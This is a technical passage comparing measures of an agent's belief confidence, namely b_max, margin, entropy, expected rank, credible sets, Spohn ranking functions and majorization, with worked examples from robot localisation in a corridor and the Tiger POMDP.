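Bechhoefer (2015), in *Hidden Markov models for stochastic thermodynamics*, gives some evidence that the margin is a useful warning. In his example, a system with two states switches with probability 0.2 at each step, and the sensor observing it is wrong 30% of the time. He notes that when the most probable state is not the true one, the two probabilities are often close together. However, several wrong readings in a row can still make the agent confident in the wrong state. Suppose that a long series of correct readings has brought b_max to its highest possible value, about 0.85 in this system, and that three wrong readings follow while the state stays the same. After the first, the true state has probability 0.513 and the margin is 0.03. After the third, the agent gives the wrong state probability 0.789, and the margin of 0.58 is too large to serve as a warning.

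Because the system can change between readings, b_max cannot exceed 0.85, however much evidence the agent gathers. A monitor that blocked actions whenever b_max was below a threshold of 0.9 would therefore block every action.

The margin also leaves out the probabilities of all states below the top two. It is 0 for both belief A and a uniform belief over all five cells, so it doesn't reflect that a robot with belief A has ruled out three of them.

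### Gaps in probability

"Distance from the mode" can refer to a gap in probability or to a distance in space. The simplest probability version adds up the gaps between the mode and every state:

$$\sum_{s}\big(b_{\max}-b(s)\big) = n\,b_{\max}-1$$

The sum seems to use the whole distribution, but the individual probabilities add up to 1 and drop out. Only b_max and the number of states remain. Dividing by the largest possible value, n − 1, gives a trustworthiness score from 0 to 1:

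$$\frac{n\,b_{\max}-1}{n-1}$$

This is 0.375 for belief A and 0.5 for belief B.

The formula comes from work on opinion surveys. Wilcox (1967), in *Indices of Qualitative Variation*, wanted measures of spread for answers that have no natural order, where a mean or standard deviation makes no sense. He required each index to be 0 only when all cases fall in one category and 1 only when every category has the same number of cases. His index of deviation from the mode is one minus the score above, which gives 0.625 for belief A and 0.5 for belief B. He points out that it is a standardised form of Linton Freeman's older variation ratio, the proportion of cases outside the modal category, which corresponds to 1 − b_max. Wilcox (1973) calls the index DM, and Gombin (2018), in *Indices of Qualitative variation*, provides an R function for it.

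Standardising makes the score depend on the list of states, as it does for entropy. Belief A scores 0 if the list contains only cells 1 and 2, and 0.495 if 95 impossible cells are added to the original five. Plain b_max is 0.5 in both cases.

Another version, an external score, takes the gap at the true state, b_max − b(s), where s is the robot's actual state. With belief B, it is 0 if the robot is in cell 1 and 0.5 if it is anywhere else. This is a strange way to grade a belief, because a uniform belief gives every state the same probability and so always gets a perfect 0.

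An agent can compute the average of this gap under its own belief, which turns it into an internal score:

$$\sum_s b(s)\big(b_{\max}-b(s)\big) = b_{\max}-\sum_s b(s)^2$$

The average gap does not measure spread, because it is 0 both when one state has all the probability (1 − 1) and when five states are equally likely (0.2 − 0.2). It is also 0 for belief A, and it is 0.2 for belief B. In the Tiger problem, it is 0 before the agent has heard anything, 0.105 after one report and 0.028 after two that agree. If a monitor used it as an untrustworthiness score, the agent would be rated most trustworthy before it had heard any reports.

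### Physical distance

When the states are places, a designer can measure how far the robot is likely to be from its best guess. If d(s, m) is the distance between state s and the mode m, the expected distance is

$$D(b) = \sum_s b(s)\,d(s,m)$$

| Belief over the five cells | b_max | Entropy (bits) | Expected distance from the mode (cells) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
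| (0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.6 | 1.771 | 1 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.6 | 1.771 | 0.6 |

A tie between neighbouring cells has the same entropy and b_max as a tie between opposite ends of the corridor, but the expected distance is four times as large for the opposite ends. Expected distance violates the relabelling requirement by design, since it changes when the same probabilities move to other cells. It requires a meaningful distance between states, so it suits cells on a map but not a list of attack modes.

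*On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016), a security paper, uses a more general form of this idea, in which a gain function assigns a value to each guess for each true value of the secret. If an exact guess is worth 1 and any other guess is worth 0, the best expected gain is b_max, and min-entropy is its negative logarithm. Other gain functions give partial credit, which a robot designer might want for a guess that is one cell off.

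When the size of an error matters, the mode may not be the best guess. Under the belief (0.4, 0, 0, 0.3, 0.3), the mode is cell 1, and the expected distance from it is 2.1 cells. The expected distance from cell 4 is only 1.5 cells, because the robot is probably at that end of the corridor. To estimate the position error, a designer should use the smallest expected distance from any cell.

### Ties, jumps and fine grids

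When several states tie for most probable, there is no single best guess. Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describes a robot in a circular corridor of 26 cells with three identical doors. Its sensor detects whether it is at a door with 90% accuracy. The robot starts with a uniform belief over the cells, moves, and detects a door. If each door is one cell wide, the update gives each door cell a probability of 0.18 and each of the other 23 cells 0.02. A program that reports a single mode must pick one of the three doors arbitrarily, and the expected physical distance can depend on that choice. The robot can resolve the tie by moving on, because the doors are unevenly spaced and a second detection fits one starting point better than the others.

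When two states are nearly tied, a small change in the belief can move the mode to a distant state. Suppose a robot's belief is (0.52, 0, 0, 0, 0.48), and it makes an observation that is 1.2 times as likely in cell 5 as in cell 1. The belief becomes (0.474, 0, 0, 0, 0.526). The mode moves from one end of the corridor to the other, but b_max only rises from 0.52 to 0.526. A controller that steers by the mode would reverse its plans, while a monitor that records only b_max would show almost no change. Recording the margin would show the near-tie, and recording the position of the mode would show the jump.

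b_max also depends on the grid. If a robot is equally likely to be anywhere within a single metre-long cell, b_max is 1. If that cell is divided into centimetre strips, b_max falls to 0.01, although the robot's knowledge is the same. The expected physical distance is less sensitive to this, because it can't exceed one metre however thin the strips are. An uneven grid can also move the mode. If a designer divides only cell 1 of belief B into ten equal parts, each part has probability 0.06, and the mode shifts to the four undivided cells, which have probability 0.1 each and lie outside the region where the robot is 60% likely to be.

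### What acting on the mode costs

Many robots act on the mode anyway. *Parametric POMDPs for Planning in Continuous State Spaces*, a thesis on robot navigation, observes that localisation programs usually maintain a full distribution, while control programs often assume that a single state such as the mode is correct. When uncertainty is significant, this can lead to serious control errors. The appeal is computational. Planning for a known state is far easier than planning over beliefs, and Cassandra, Kaelbling and Kurien (1996), in *Acting Uncertainty*, explored heuristic strategies in simulation and on a robot because the best policy is generally intractable to compute. Spaan gives the most-likely-state rule as

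$$\pi(b) = \pi^*\big(\arg\max_s b(s)\big)$$

where π* is the best policy for an agent that can see the state. The rule takes the same action at a b_max of 0.51 as at 0.99.

Sulyok and Karacs (2022), in *Towards Using Fully Observable Policies for POMDPs*, measured what an agent loses by ignoring every state except the most probable one. Their agent plays noughts and crosses and sees its opponent's moves only through a randomly placed window that reveals part of the board before each turn. The game is small enough for the agent to compute its belief exactly. One policy rates each move by its average value over all possible boards, weighted by probability. The other considers only the most probable board, or weights the top boards equally if several tie. A win earns 1, and a loss or an illegal move earns −1.

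| Size of the window | Average return, all boards | Average return, most probable boards only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 0.215 | −0.197 |
| 2 × 1 | 0.316 | 0.019 |
| 2 × 2 | 0.532 | 0.279 |
| 3 × 1 | 0.592 | 0.200 |
| 3 × 2 | 0.813 | 0.632 |

Each figure is an average over 1,000 games, with a margin of error of about 0.06. The policy that uses all boards does better at every window size, and with the smallest window the other policy loses more games than it wins. The window's position is random, so neither policy can choose where to look, and the difference comes entirely from how they use the same belief. The rules probably enlarge this difference, because playing on an occupied square ends the game, and a square that is empty on the most probable board may be occupied on many others.

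The loss can be greater when the agent can gather information. An agent that knows the state has no use for observations, and *Rollout Heuristics for Online Stochastic Contingent Planning* (2023) points out that any heuristic based on a single state therefore gives no estimate of an observation's value. In the Tiger problem, an agent that follows the most-likely-state rule opens a door at once without listening, for an expected reward of −45. MIT's notes give another example, a junction with a reward of 100 on one side and −100 on the other, and a nearby map that shows which side is which. An agent that follows the rule picks a side without looking at the map and gets 0 on average.

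*Rollout Heuristics for Online Stochastic Contingent Planning* replaces the single state with a set of possible states. The planner allows an action only if its preconditions hold in every state in the set, and a sensing action removes the states that are inconsistent with its result. *Motion Planning for Global Localization in Non-Gaussian Belief Spaces* (2015) applies a similar idea to a robot whose belief has several separate peaks, and it gives the highest peak no special treatment. For each peak, the planner picks a target place where a visit would confirm or refute the hypothesis that the robot is at that peak. It then simulates the candidate routes and, among those that avoid collisions, chooses the one expected to eliminate the most uncertainty.

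According to MIT's notes, the most-likely-state rule is a bad approximation in general but provably optimal for linear-quadratic-Gaussian systems, where the state changes linearly, the penalty grows with the square of the error and all noise follows a bell curve. The belief is then also a bell curve, so its mode equals its mean and there is no second peak. In the standard version, the agent's actions also don't affect how fast its uncertainty shrinks, so it gains nothing by going out of its way to observe.

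Outside such systems, acting on the mode is reasonable when the same action is best in every state that has appreciable probability. For example, a robot whose belief is split between cells 1 and 2 should drive east from either if its goal is in cell 5. Acting on the mode is also reasonable when b_max is high and a wrong action loses little reward. If the wrong action earns at most L less than the right one, and the belief is correct, acting on the mode loses at most (1 − b_max)L on average compared with knowing the state. For the Tiger agent choosing between the doors, L is 110, so this bound is 16.5 at a belief of 0.85 and 3.3 at 0.970.

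## Measures based on the ranking of states

A state's rank is its position when the states are sorted from most to least probable, so the mode has rank 1. Unlike b_max or the margin, the sorted list covers every state. Among scores built on this list, the expected rank and the size of the credible set use all the probabilities, while a purely ordinal scheme uses only the order of the states.

### The rank of the true state

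In a test where the true state is known, the rank of that state is an external score. Under belief B = (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the rank is 1 when the robot is in cell 1. The other four cells tie for ranks 2 to 5, so it makes sense to give each the average, 3.5. A program that breaks the tie by list order would give rank 2 to cell 2 and rank 5 to cell 5, although both have probability 0.1.

Computer security researchers use this score to evaluate side-channel attacks, in which an attacker measures something physical, such as a chip's power consumption, to work out its secret key. The measurements make some keys more probable than others, and the rank of the true key is the number of keys the attacker has to try, starting with the most probable. Tănăsescu, Choudary and colleagues (2021) describe the average of this number as an important metric for this purpose.

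The rank of the true state does not reveal overconfidence. After two agreeing reports, the Tiger agent that overestimates its hearing holds a belief of 0.970 when the correct value is 0.692. Its best guess is right 69.2% of the time, so the average rank of the true state is 1.308. An agent with the correct belief of 0.692 makes the same guess and gets the same average rank. The overconfident agent would do worse on both the Brier score and surprisal.

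### The expected number of guesses

A running agent can average the ranks under its own belief. If p₁ is the largest probability, p₂ the next largest and so on, the expected rank is

$$E(b) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} i\,p_i$$

In *Guessing and Entropy*, Massey (1994) studied this quantity as the average number of guesses a codebreaker needs when trying one key at a time until one works. Trying keys in decreasing order of probability minimizes this average. If the codebreaker tries a key with probability 0.1 first and one with probability 0.6 second, swapping them lowers the average by 0.5, and swapping any other pair in the wrong order also lowers it. If every check takes a robot the same effort, the expected rank is the average number of places it must check to find an object.

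For the corridor beliefs:

- A = (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0): 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5
- B = (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1): 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × (2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 2.0
- uniform: 0.2 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 3

Malone and Sullivan, in *Guesswork is not a substitute for Entropy*, give the general value for n equally likely states, (n + 1)/2. A trustworthiness score from 0 to 1 follows:

$$\frac{n+1-2E(b)}{n-1}$$

The normalised score is 0.75 for belief A, 0.5 for belief B and 0 for the uniform belief. Like other normalised scores, it depends on which states are listed. Adding 95 impossible cells to the corridor raises belief A's score to 0.990, although the belief's expected rank stays at 1.5.

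The expected rank is concave because it is the smallest average number of guesses over all guessing orders. Under a correct model, an observation therefore cannot raise it on average, and lowers it on average only if some result would change the best order. With two states, the expected rank is 2 − b_max, so a second report in the Tiger problem has no value by either measure.

For any fixed order of guessing, the average number of guesses is a weighted sum of the probabilities. The expected rank is the smallest of these sums, so its negative is convex and piecewise linear. The planning algorithms that Araya-López and colleagues adapted to belief-dependent rewards require a reward of this form, so they can use the negative expected rank directly but must approximate entropy. However, each order adds a piece, so five cells give 120 pieces and ten give more than 3.6 million.

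A long list of improbable states can dominate the expected rank. If one state has probability 0.99 and 1,000 others share the remaining 0.01 equally, the expected rank is about 6, although the first guess is right 99 times in 100. Massey proves that the expected rank is at least 2^H/4 + 1 when the entropy H is at least 2 bits, and that a low entropy sets no useful upper limit on it. Malone and Sullivan conclude that the expected rank may be a poor measure of how guessable a secret is, since an attacker would usually succeed at once. It is still informative for a search robot, because one search in a hundred would take about 500 checks.

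### The size of the credible set

A credible set is the smallest set of states whose probabilities sum to at least a chosen level. At level 0.85, the set contains two states for belief A and four for belief B, because B's top three states have a total probability of only 0.8. Security researchers call the size of this set the work factor, the number of guesses an attacker must be ready to make to succeed with a given probability. *The Disparity between Work and Entropy in Cryptology* (Pliam, 1998) links both the work factor and the expected rank to the time a brute-force attack takes.

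The choice of level can reverse the order of the two beliefs:

| Level | States needed by A | States needed by B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.85 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 5 |

Averaging the size of the credible set over all levels from 0 to 1 gives the expected rank. For belief B, the set contains one state at levels up to 0.6 and one more for each further 0.1, so the average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × (2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 2.0. The size at a single level is less sensitive to a long tail than this average. If one state has probability 0.99 and 1,000 others share the remaining 0.01, the credible set at level 0.95 contains one state.

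If the belief is right, the set contains the true state with a probability of at least the chosen level. Conformal prediction sets get this guarantee from test data instead. The actual probability can be higher than the level because the set can't include part of a state. At level 0.85, belief A's set always contains the true state, and belief B's contains it 90% of the time.

*Belief Revision from Probability* (Goodman and Salow, 2023) uses nearly the same construction as a philosophical account of belief. On this account, an agent believes that the truth lies in a set of the most probable answers to a question. An answer is in the set if the answers more probable than it have a total probability below the threshold, so tied answers are either all included or all excluded. With a threshold of 0.85, the set for belief B contains all five cells, because only cell 1 is more probable than the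 tied cells 2 to 5, and its probability is 0.6. The plain definition leaves out one of the four tied cells, and the choice of which is arbitrary.

One example is a fair coin flipped until it lands heads. At a threshold of 0.99, an observer believes that heads will come within the next seven flips. After each tail, the observer believes the same about the next seven, so the set of flips on which heads may first come stays the same size. But if the observer leaves before the first flip and later learns only that heads came within seven flips, the set shrinks to six. Learning something the observer already believed can thus justify believing more, because a conclusion that was only probable becomes evidence.

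It is a serious error for a program to treat its own credible set as evidence. Suppose a robot with belief B keeps only the states in its 0.85 set, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, and repeats this at every step to save computing time. The first rescaling gives the four remaining cells probabilities of (0.667, 0.111, 0.111, 0.111), and three of them are now enough to reach 0.85. The second gives (0.75, 0.125, 0.125), where two are enough, and the third gives (0.857, 0.143), where one is enough. After the fourth, the robot is certain that it is in cell 1, although it has observed nothing and the correct probability is still 0.6.

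The size of the set also depends on how finely the designer divides the world, even when the observer's knowledge stays the same. Goodman and Salow consider 100 flips of a fair coin. If the states are the possible numbers of heads, a credible set at level 0.85 contains 15 of the 101 totals. If the states are exact sequences of heads and tails, they are all equally likely, so the set must contain 85% of them.

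### Keeping only the order

A purely ordinal scheme discards the probabilities after sorting. It can't distinguish (0.51, 0.49) from (0.99, 0.01), because the first state leads in both. A score that uses only the order and ignores the states' labels can depend only on where ties occur in the ranking, so it has the same value for every five-state belief without ties. It can distinguish belief A from belief B only because A has a tie at the top and B does not.

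Orderings serve a different purpose in belief revision, the theory of how an agent should change its mind. The agent orders all states by plausibility and believes that the true state is among the most plausible ones. When it learns something, it moves to the most plausible states that fit the new information. Hunter (2014), in *Belief Revision and Trust*, extends this scheme to an agent that receives reports from others. For example, a patient may believe a doctor about an infection but not about a diamond. Hunter adds numerical distances between states to settle conflicts between sources that the agent trusts to different degrees.

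One attraction of orderings is that people can supply them without stating any probabilities. An expert may be sure that a flat battery is more likely than a broken starter and have no idea of the exact figures. For single states, some set of probabilities always fits such an ordering. Comparisons between groups of states are harder. van Eijck and Renne (2014), in *Belief as Willingness to Bet*, recount that the statistician Bruno de Finetti proposed five natural conditions for such comparisons and conjectured that any ordering that met them would match some probability distribution. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg disproved this in 1959 with five states, a to e, and four judgements:

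- c is less likely than a or b;
- b or d is less likely than a or c;
- a or e is less likely than b or c;
- a, b or c is less likely than d or e.

An expert could make all four judgements without breaking de Finetti's conditions, but no probabilities fit them. The probabilities on the "less likely" sides add up to 2a + 2b + 2c + d + e, and so do those on the other sides, but the first total would have to be smaller than the second. An expert who makes only comparative judgements can therefore describe a belief that no probability distribution can represent, unless a program also checks a stronger condition.

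### Spohn's degrees of disbelief

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn devised ranking functions, which keep the order of the states and add a coarse measure of the gaps between them. *Ranking Theory*, by Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn, explains that a ranking function gives each state a degree of disbelief, κ, which is a non-negative whole number or infinity. At least one state must have degree 0, which means that the agent does not disbelieve it at all. Philosophers call these degrees ranks, but they are not positions in a sorted list, since many states can share a degree and some degrees can go unused.

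Three rules extend the degrees from states to claims, where a claim is a set of states:

$$\kappa(A) = \min_{s \in A}\kappa(s) \qquad \kappa(A \mid E) = \kappa(A \cap E) - \kappa(E) \qquad \text{firmness of belief in } A = \kappa(\text{not } A)$$

The first rule makes a claim as believable as the most believable state in which it is true. The second rule updates on evidence E by subtraction, whereas probability theory uses division. The third rule sets an agent's degree of belief in a claim equal to its degree of disbelief in the claim's negation.

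Their example is an unknown creature called Tweetie, which may or may not be a bird, be a penguin and be able to fly:

| | Bird, not a penguin | Bird and penguin | Neither | Penguin, not a bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can fly | 0 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| Cannot fly | 2 | 1 | 0 | 8 |

At first the agent has no opinion on whether Tweetie can fly, because both rows contain a 0. If it learns that Tweetie is a bird, the lowest degree is 0 for flying and 1 for not flying, so the agent believes with firmness 1 that Tweetie can fly. If it learns instead that Tweetie is a penguin, the lowest degrees are 4 for flying and 1 for not flying. Subtracting 1, the degree of "penguin", leaves 3 and 0, so the agent believes with firmness 3 that Tweetie cannot fly.

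Evidence can also be uncertain, and it then shifts the degrees by a limited amount. In the Tiger problem, suppose each report of the tiger behind one door cancels 1 degree of disbelief that the tiger is there or, if there is none to cancel, adds 1 degree of disbelief that it is behind the other door. The firmness of the agent's belief then equals the number of reports by which one side leads. The best policy is to listen until one side leads by two reports, so the agent should open a door when firmness reaches 2.

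This unit doesn't correspond to a fixed probability. Firmness 2 corresponds to a belief of 0.970 if the agent's hearing is right 85% of the time, but only 0.775 if it is right 65% of the time. Kern-Isberner and colleagues show how to measure an agent's degrees from the way it gives up beliefs, but this method fixes them only up to a multiplying constant. They liken the resulting difficulty to that of comparing how much two people value something. A monitor may therefore need different firmness thresholds for agents with different sensors.

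Under the minimum rule, an agent that believes two claims also believes that both are true. Spohn and his co-authors regard this kind of consistency as basic to belief, but probability thresholds don't ensure it. At a threshold of 0.85, a robot with belief B would believe that it is not in cell 4 (probability 0.9) and that it is not in cell 5 (also 0.9), but not that it is outside both (0.8).

### Small probabilities that do not add up

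Goldszmidt and Pearl (1996), in *Qualitative probabilities for default reasoning, belief revision, and causal modeling*, interpret the degrees as orders of magnitude of probability. A claim has degree n if its probability is of the order of εⁿ, where ε is an extremely small number. The agent believes the negation of a claim at degree 1, believes it strongly at degree 2, and very strongly at degree 3. The minimum rule then approximates addition, since ε + ε² is almost the same as ε. Spohn and his co-authors don't accept this reading as a justification, because beliefs defined as high probability would lose the consistency they require.

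Real probabilities are not infinitesimal, so a program has to choose a definite base. Darwiche and Goldszmidt (2013), in *On the Relation between Kappa Calculus and Probabilistic Reasoning*, give a probability p the degree k for which

$$\varepsilon^{k+1} < p \le \varepsilon^{k}$$

Suppose a belief has a mode with probability 0.1 and 1,000 other states with probability 0.0009 each. With base 0.1, the mode gets degree 1 and every other state gets degree 3. Subtracting 1 from each degree, so that the lowest is 0, gives the mode degree 0 and the other states degree 2. By the minimum rule, the claim "the true state is not the mode" also has degree 2. The agent therefore strongly believes that the mode is the true state, although there is a 90% probability that it is not.

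The error comes from converting to degrees before combining the states. If the program first adds up the probabilities, "not the mode" has probability 0.9 and degree 0, while the mode has degree 1, so the agent disbelieves the mode. If it converts first, the minimum rule makes 1,000 states together count as no more likely than one of them. A smaller base does not help. With a base of 0.001, the agent still believes in the mode, with firmness 1. With a base of 0.0001, every state has degree 0, and the agent avoids the mistake only because it no longer believes anything.

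Scores that retain the probabilities do not have this problem. For the same belief, b_max is 0.1, the expected rank is about 451 out of 1,001, and the credible set at level 0.85 contains 835 states.

Goodman and Salow raise a similar objection to a theory by Lin and Kelly, in which an agent rules out any answer that is much less likely than some other answer. They imagine a deck that has a probability of 0.1 of being a trick deck of 52 aces of spades and is otherwise fair. Each of the 52 possible draws from a fair deck has a probability of about 0.017. If the agent rules out answers less than a fifth as likely as the most likely one, it rules out all 52 and believes that the deck is a trick deck. With more cards, each fair draw is less likely, so the agent would believe in the trick deck even if its probability were far below 0.1. The theory only compares answers in pairs, whereas a credible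 set also depends on their total probability.

Goldszmidt and Pearl acknowledge that small probabilities do not accumulate in their scheme. They consider this limitation a reasonable tradeoff for consistent beliefs in everyday reasoning, where chains of inference are short. Two experiments on a car that will not start give some idea of when the limitation does little harm.

Darwiche and Goldszmidt compared the order of six possible faults under full probabilities and under degrees of disbelief, for eight combinations of symptoms. With base 0.2, the orders agreed in all eight cases, apart from ties that the degrees introduced. With base 0.02, the two most likely faults swapped order in three cases. The degrees also generally overstated how firmly the evidence pointed to a fault, which matters more for a confidence score than for a diagnosis because the score is meant to measure that firmness.

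In *An Experimental Comparison of Numerical and Qualitative Probabilistic Reasoning*, Henrion, Provan and colleagues (2013) ran 116 test cases on a similar model and recorded the probability that each method gave to the true fault. For the degrees, they divided the probability equally among the faults with the lowest degree. The two methods performed almost identically when the average prior probability of a fault was at most about 0.03, but the degrees did much worse above that. The scheme works better when faults are rare because one explanation is then usually clearly more probable than the others.

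The number of faults that share the lowest degree is itself an internal score. In the experiment, its average fell from 7 with one symptom to 1.21 with ten, when usually only one fault had the lowest degree. But even with ten symptoms, both methods gave the true fault an average probability of only about 0.47, because some kinds of fault were indistinguishable in the model. A monitor that used only this score would therefore have greatly overestimated how often the diagnosis was right.

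### Distorted beliefs and near-ties

The best argument for using the order is that it can stay the same even when the probabilities are distorted. Suppose an overconfident agent squares the probabilities of belief B and rescales them to (0.9, 0.025, 0.025, 0.025, 0.025). Entropy falls from 1.771 to 0.669 bits and b_max rises from 0.6 to 0.9, but the order of the cells and the rank of the true state don't change. A user who knows only that the probabilities are exaggerated can still rely on the order.

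Not every score that uses ranks has this protection. The same distortion lowers the expected rank from 2.0 to 1.25 and shrinks the credible set at level 0.85 from four states to one, because both depend on the probabilities. Spohn's degrees roughly double, since they grow with the logarithm of the ratio between probabilities. The order of the states does not change, but it contains almost no information about how concentrated the belief is.

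Some sources of overconfidence can change the order of the states. Suppose a Tiger agent has good reason to give the left-hand door a probability of 0.2, and then hears the tiger on the left. If its hearing is right 60% of the time, the correct new probability is 0.273, and the right-hand door still ranks first. An agent that assumes 85% accuracy gets 0.586 and ranks the left-hand door first. Misjudging a sensor's accuracy changes the order when the sensor's evidence conflicts with other evidence and the error is large enough to change which evidence outweighs the other.

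When states have nearly equal probabilities, even a small error can change their ranks a lot. Take the belief (0.21, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.19), with the robot in cell 5. The true state has rank 5, the worst possible. If an error moves a probability of 0.02 from cell 1 to cell 5, the true state has rank 1, the best possible, although its surprisal only changes from 2.40 to 2.25 bits. The expected rank is much more stable than the individual ranks it averages. It is 2.96 in both cases, and moving a probability of 0.02 between two cells of a five-cell corridor can never change it by more than 0.08.

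Grouping similar probabilities only moves the jumps to the boundaries between groups, although Darwiche and Goldszmidt count robustness to small changes among the advantages of degrees of disbelief. With base 0.1, their rule gives belief B the degrees (0, 1, 1, 1, 1), so the robot believes that it is in cell 1. If the four smaller probabilities rise from 0.1 to 0.101, every cell has degree 0 and the robot no longer believes this. Henrion and colleagues assign a probability exactly on a boundary to the lower degree, so under their convention a robot with the original belief B already has no opinion about which cell it is in.

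## Where the measures agree and disagree

Belief A = (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0) has a lower entropy and a lower expected rank than belief B = (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), but B has the higher b_max. All three scores give the same order for many other pairs of beliefs. A test called majorization identifies pairs on which they must agree.

### Majorization

To apply the test, sort each belief from most to least probable and add up the probabilities one by one. The sum of the first k, written S_k, is the probability that the true state is among the agent's k best guesses. Belief b majorizes belief c if

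$$S_k(b) \ge S_k(c) \quad \text{for every } k$$

If the beliefs are right, an agent with belief b is then at least as likely to succeed as an agent with belief c, however many guesses they get.

| Belief | S₁ | S₂ | S₃ | S₄ | S₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A = (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B = (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |

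The belief (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0, 0) majorizes both A and B. It has lower entropy (0.971 bits) and a lower expected rank (1.4) than either, and its b_max is higher than A's and equal to B's.

Agreement on b_max follows immediately because b_max is S₁. The expected rank equals n minus the sum of S₁ through S_{n−1}, so higher cumulative sums mean a lower expected rank. For belief B, the expected rank is 5 − (0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.9) = 2.0.

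The argument for entropy takes one more step. If b majorizes c, a series of transfers turns b into c, apart from the labels of the states. Each transfer moves probability from a more probable state to a less probable one, and never more than the gap between them. For example, starting from (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0, 0), moving 0.1 from cell 1 to cell 2 gives A, while moving 0.1 from cell 2 to each of cells 3, 4 and 5 gives B. Each transfer produces a weighted average of the old belief and a copy with the two states' probabilities swapped. The belief and its copy have the same entropy, so by concavity the average has at least as much. The same argument works for Gini impurity and any other concave score that ignores labels.

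The margin over the runner-up does not follow majorization. Belief B is more spread out than (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0, 0) but has a larger margin, because scattering some of the runner-up's probability over other cells widens the margin. The margin is therefore unsuitable as a measure of concentration.

A has a smaller S₁ but a larger S₂ than B, so neither belief majorizes the other. Whenever the cumulative sums of two beliefs cross like this, one concave, label-free score rates the first as more confident and another rates the second as more confident. With two states, only S₁ can vary, so the sums can't cross and all such scores agree.

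Entropy, b_max and expected rank sometimes agree on which of two beliefs is more confident even when the cumulative sums of their sorted probabilities cross. The belief (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0) is more confident than (0.45, 0.45, 0.1, 0, 0) by b_max (0.7 against 0.45), entropy (1.357 bits against 1.369) and expected rank (1.6 against 1.65). But an agent that can make two guesses has a better chance of success with the second belief, 90% against 80%.

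### The scores side by side

Beliefs A and B involve only five cells, which limits how far the scores can diverge. A second pair has a much longer list of states:

- **P** gives one state a probability of 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among a million others.
- **Q** gives each of eight states a probability of 1/8.

| Score | A | B | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b_max | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.125 |
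| Margin | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Entropy (bits) | 1 | 1.771 | 2.462 | 3 |
| Effective number of states | 2 | 3.41 | 5.51 | 8 |
| Gini impurity | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.19 | 0.875 |
| Expected rank | 1.5 | 2.0 | about 50,001 | 4.5 |
| Size of the credible set at level 0.85 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Size of the credible set at level 0.95 | 2 | 5 | 500,001 | 8 |

Belief P is more trustworthy than Q by b_max and by entropy, but far less trustworthy by expected rank. The cumulative sums cross at the eighth guess. After seven guesses, an agent with belief P has a 90% chance of having named the true state, compared with 87.5% for an agent with belief Q. After eight, the agent with belief Q is certain to have named it, while the chance for the agent with belief P is still almost exactly 90%.

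The scores differ in how they treat P's million improbable states, which together have a probability of 0.1. These states don't affect b_max. Each has a surprisal of about 23 bits, so together they add about 2.3 bits to the entropy. Their average rank is about 500,000, so they add about 50,000 to the expected rank.

If ten million states shared the same 0.1 probability, the entropy would rise by only a third of a bit, but the expected rank would be ten times as large. The entropy reaches Q's 3 bits at about 42 million improbable states. Beyond that, among the table's single-number measures of concentration, P scores as more concentrated than Q only on b_max and Gini impurity. Either belief can have the smaller credible set, depending on the credible level.

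### The largest entropy for a given b_max

Suppose that b_max is m and that the list contains n states. The entropy splits into doubt about whether the mode is the true state and doubt about which other state is true if it is not:

$$H(b) = h(m) + (1-m)\,H(\text{rest})$$

Here h(m) = −m log₂ m − (1 − m) log₂(1 − m) is the entropy of a choice between two possibilities, and "rest" is the belief over the other n − 1 states, rescaled to sum to 1. The entropy of the rest is greatest when those states are equally likely, and it is then log₂(n − 1). The largest possible entropy is therefore

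$$H_{\max} = h(m) + (1-m)\log_2(n-1)$$

Beliefs B and P reach this upper limit on entropy, B with 0.971 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.771 bits and P with 0.469 + 0.1 × 19.93 = 2.462 bits. When b_max is at least 0.5, the smallest possible entropy is h(m), reached when all the remaining probability is on one other state, as in belief A. The standing example therefore compares the lowest-entropy belief with a b_max of 0.5 to the highest-entropy five-cell belief with a b_max of 0.6.

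| b_max | Smallest entropy (bits) | Largest entropy, 5 states | Largest entropy, 1,000,001 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 10.966 |
| 0.6 | 0.971 | 1.771 | 8.944 |
| 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.669 | 2.462 |
| 0.99 | 0.081 | 0.101 | 0.280 |

With five states, any belief with a b_max of 0.9 has a lower entropy than any belief with a b_max of 0.6. With a million and one states, the belief with a b_max of 0.9 can have the higher entropy. In the five-cell corridor, a belief with an entropy of 1 bit can have any b_max from 0.5 to about 0.83.

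The formula for the largest entropy is also the core of Fano's inequality, which the information theorist Robert Fano derived in the early 1950s. The inequality concerns an agent that guesses the state X after seeing an observation Y and is wrong with probability ε overall:

$$H(X \mid Y) \le h(\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\log_2(n-1)$$

The left side is the conditional entropy. *Generalizations of Fano's Inequality for Conditional Information Measures via Majorization Theory* (2018) presents the right side as the maximum conditional entropy possible at a given error probability. For a single belief, ε is 1 − b_max and the inequality is the limit just derived. The inequality still holds after averaging over observations because the right side is concave in ε.

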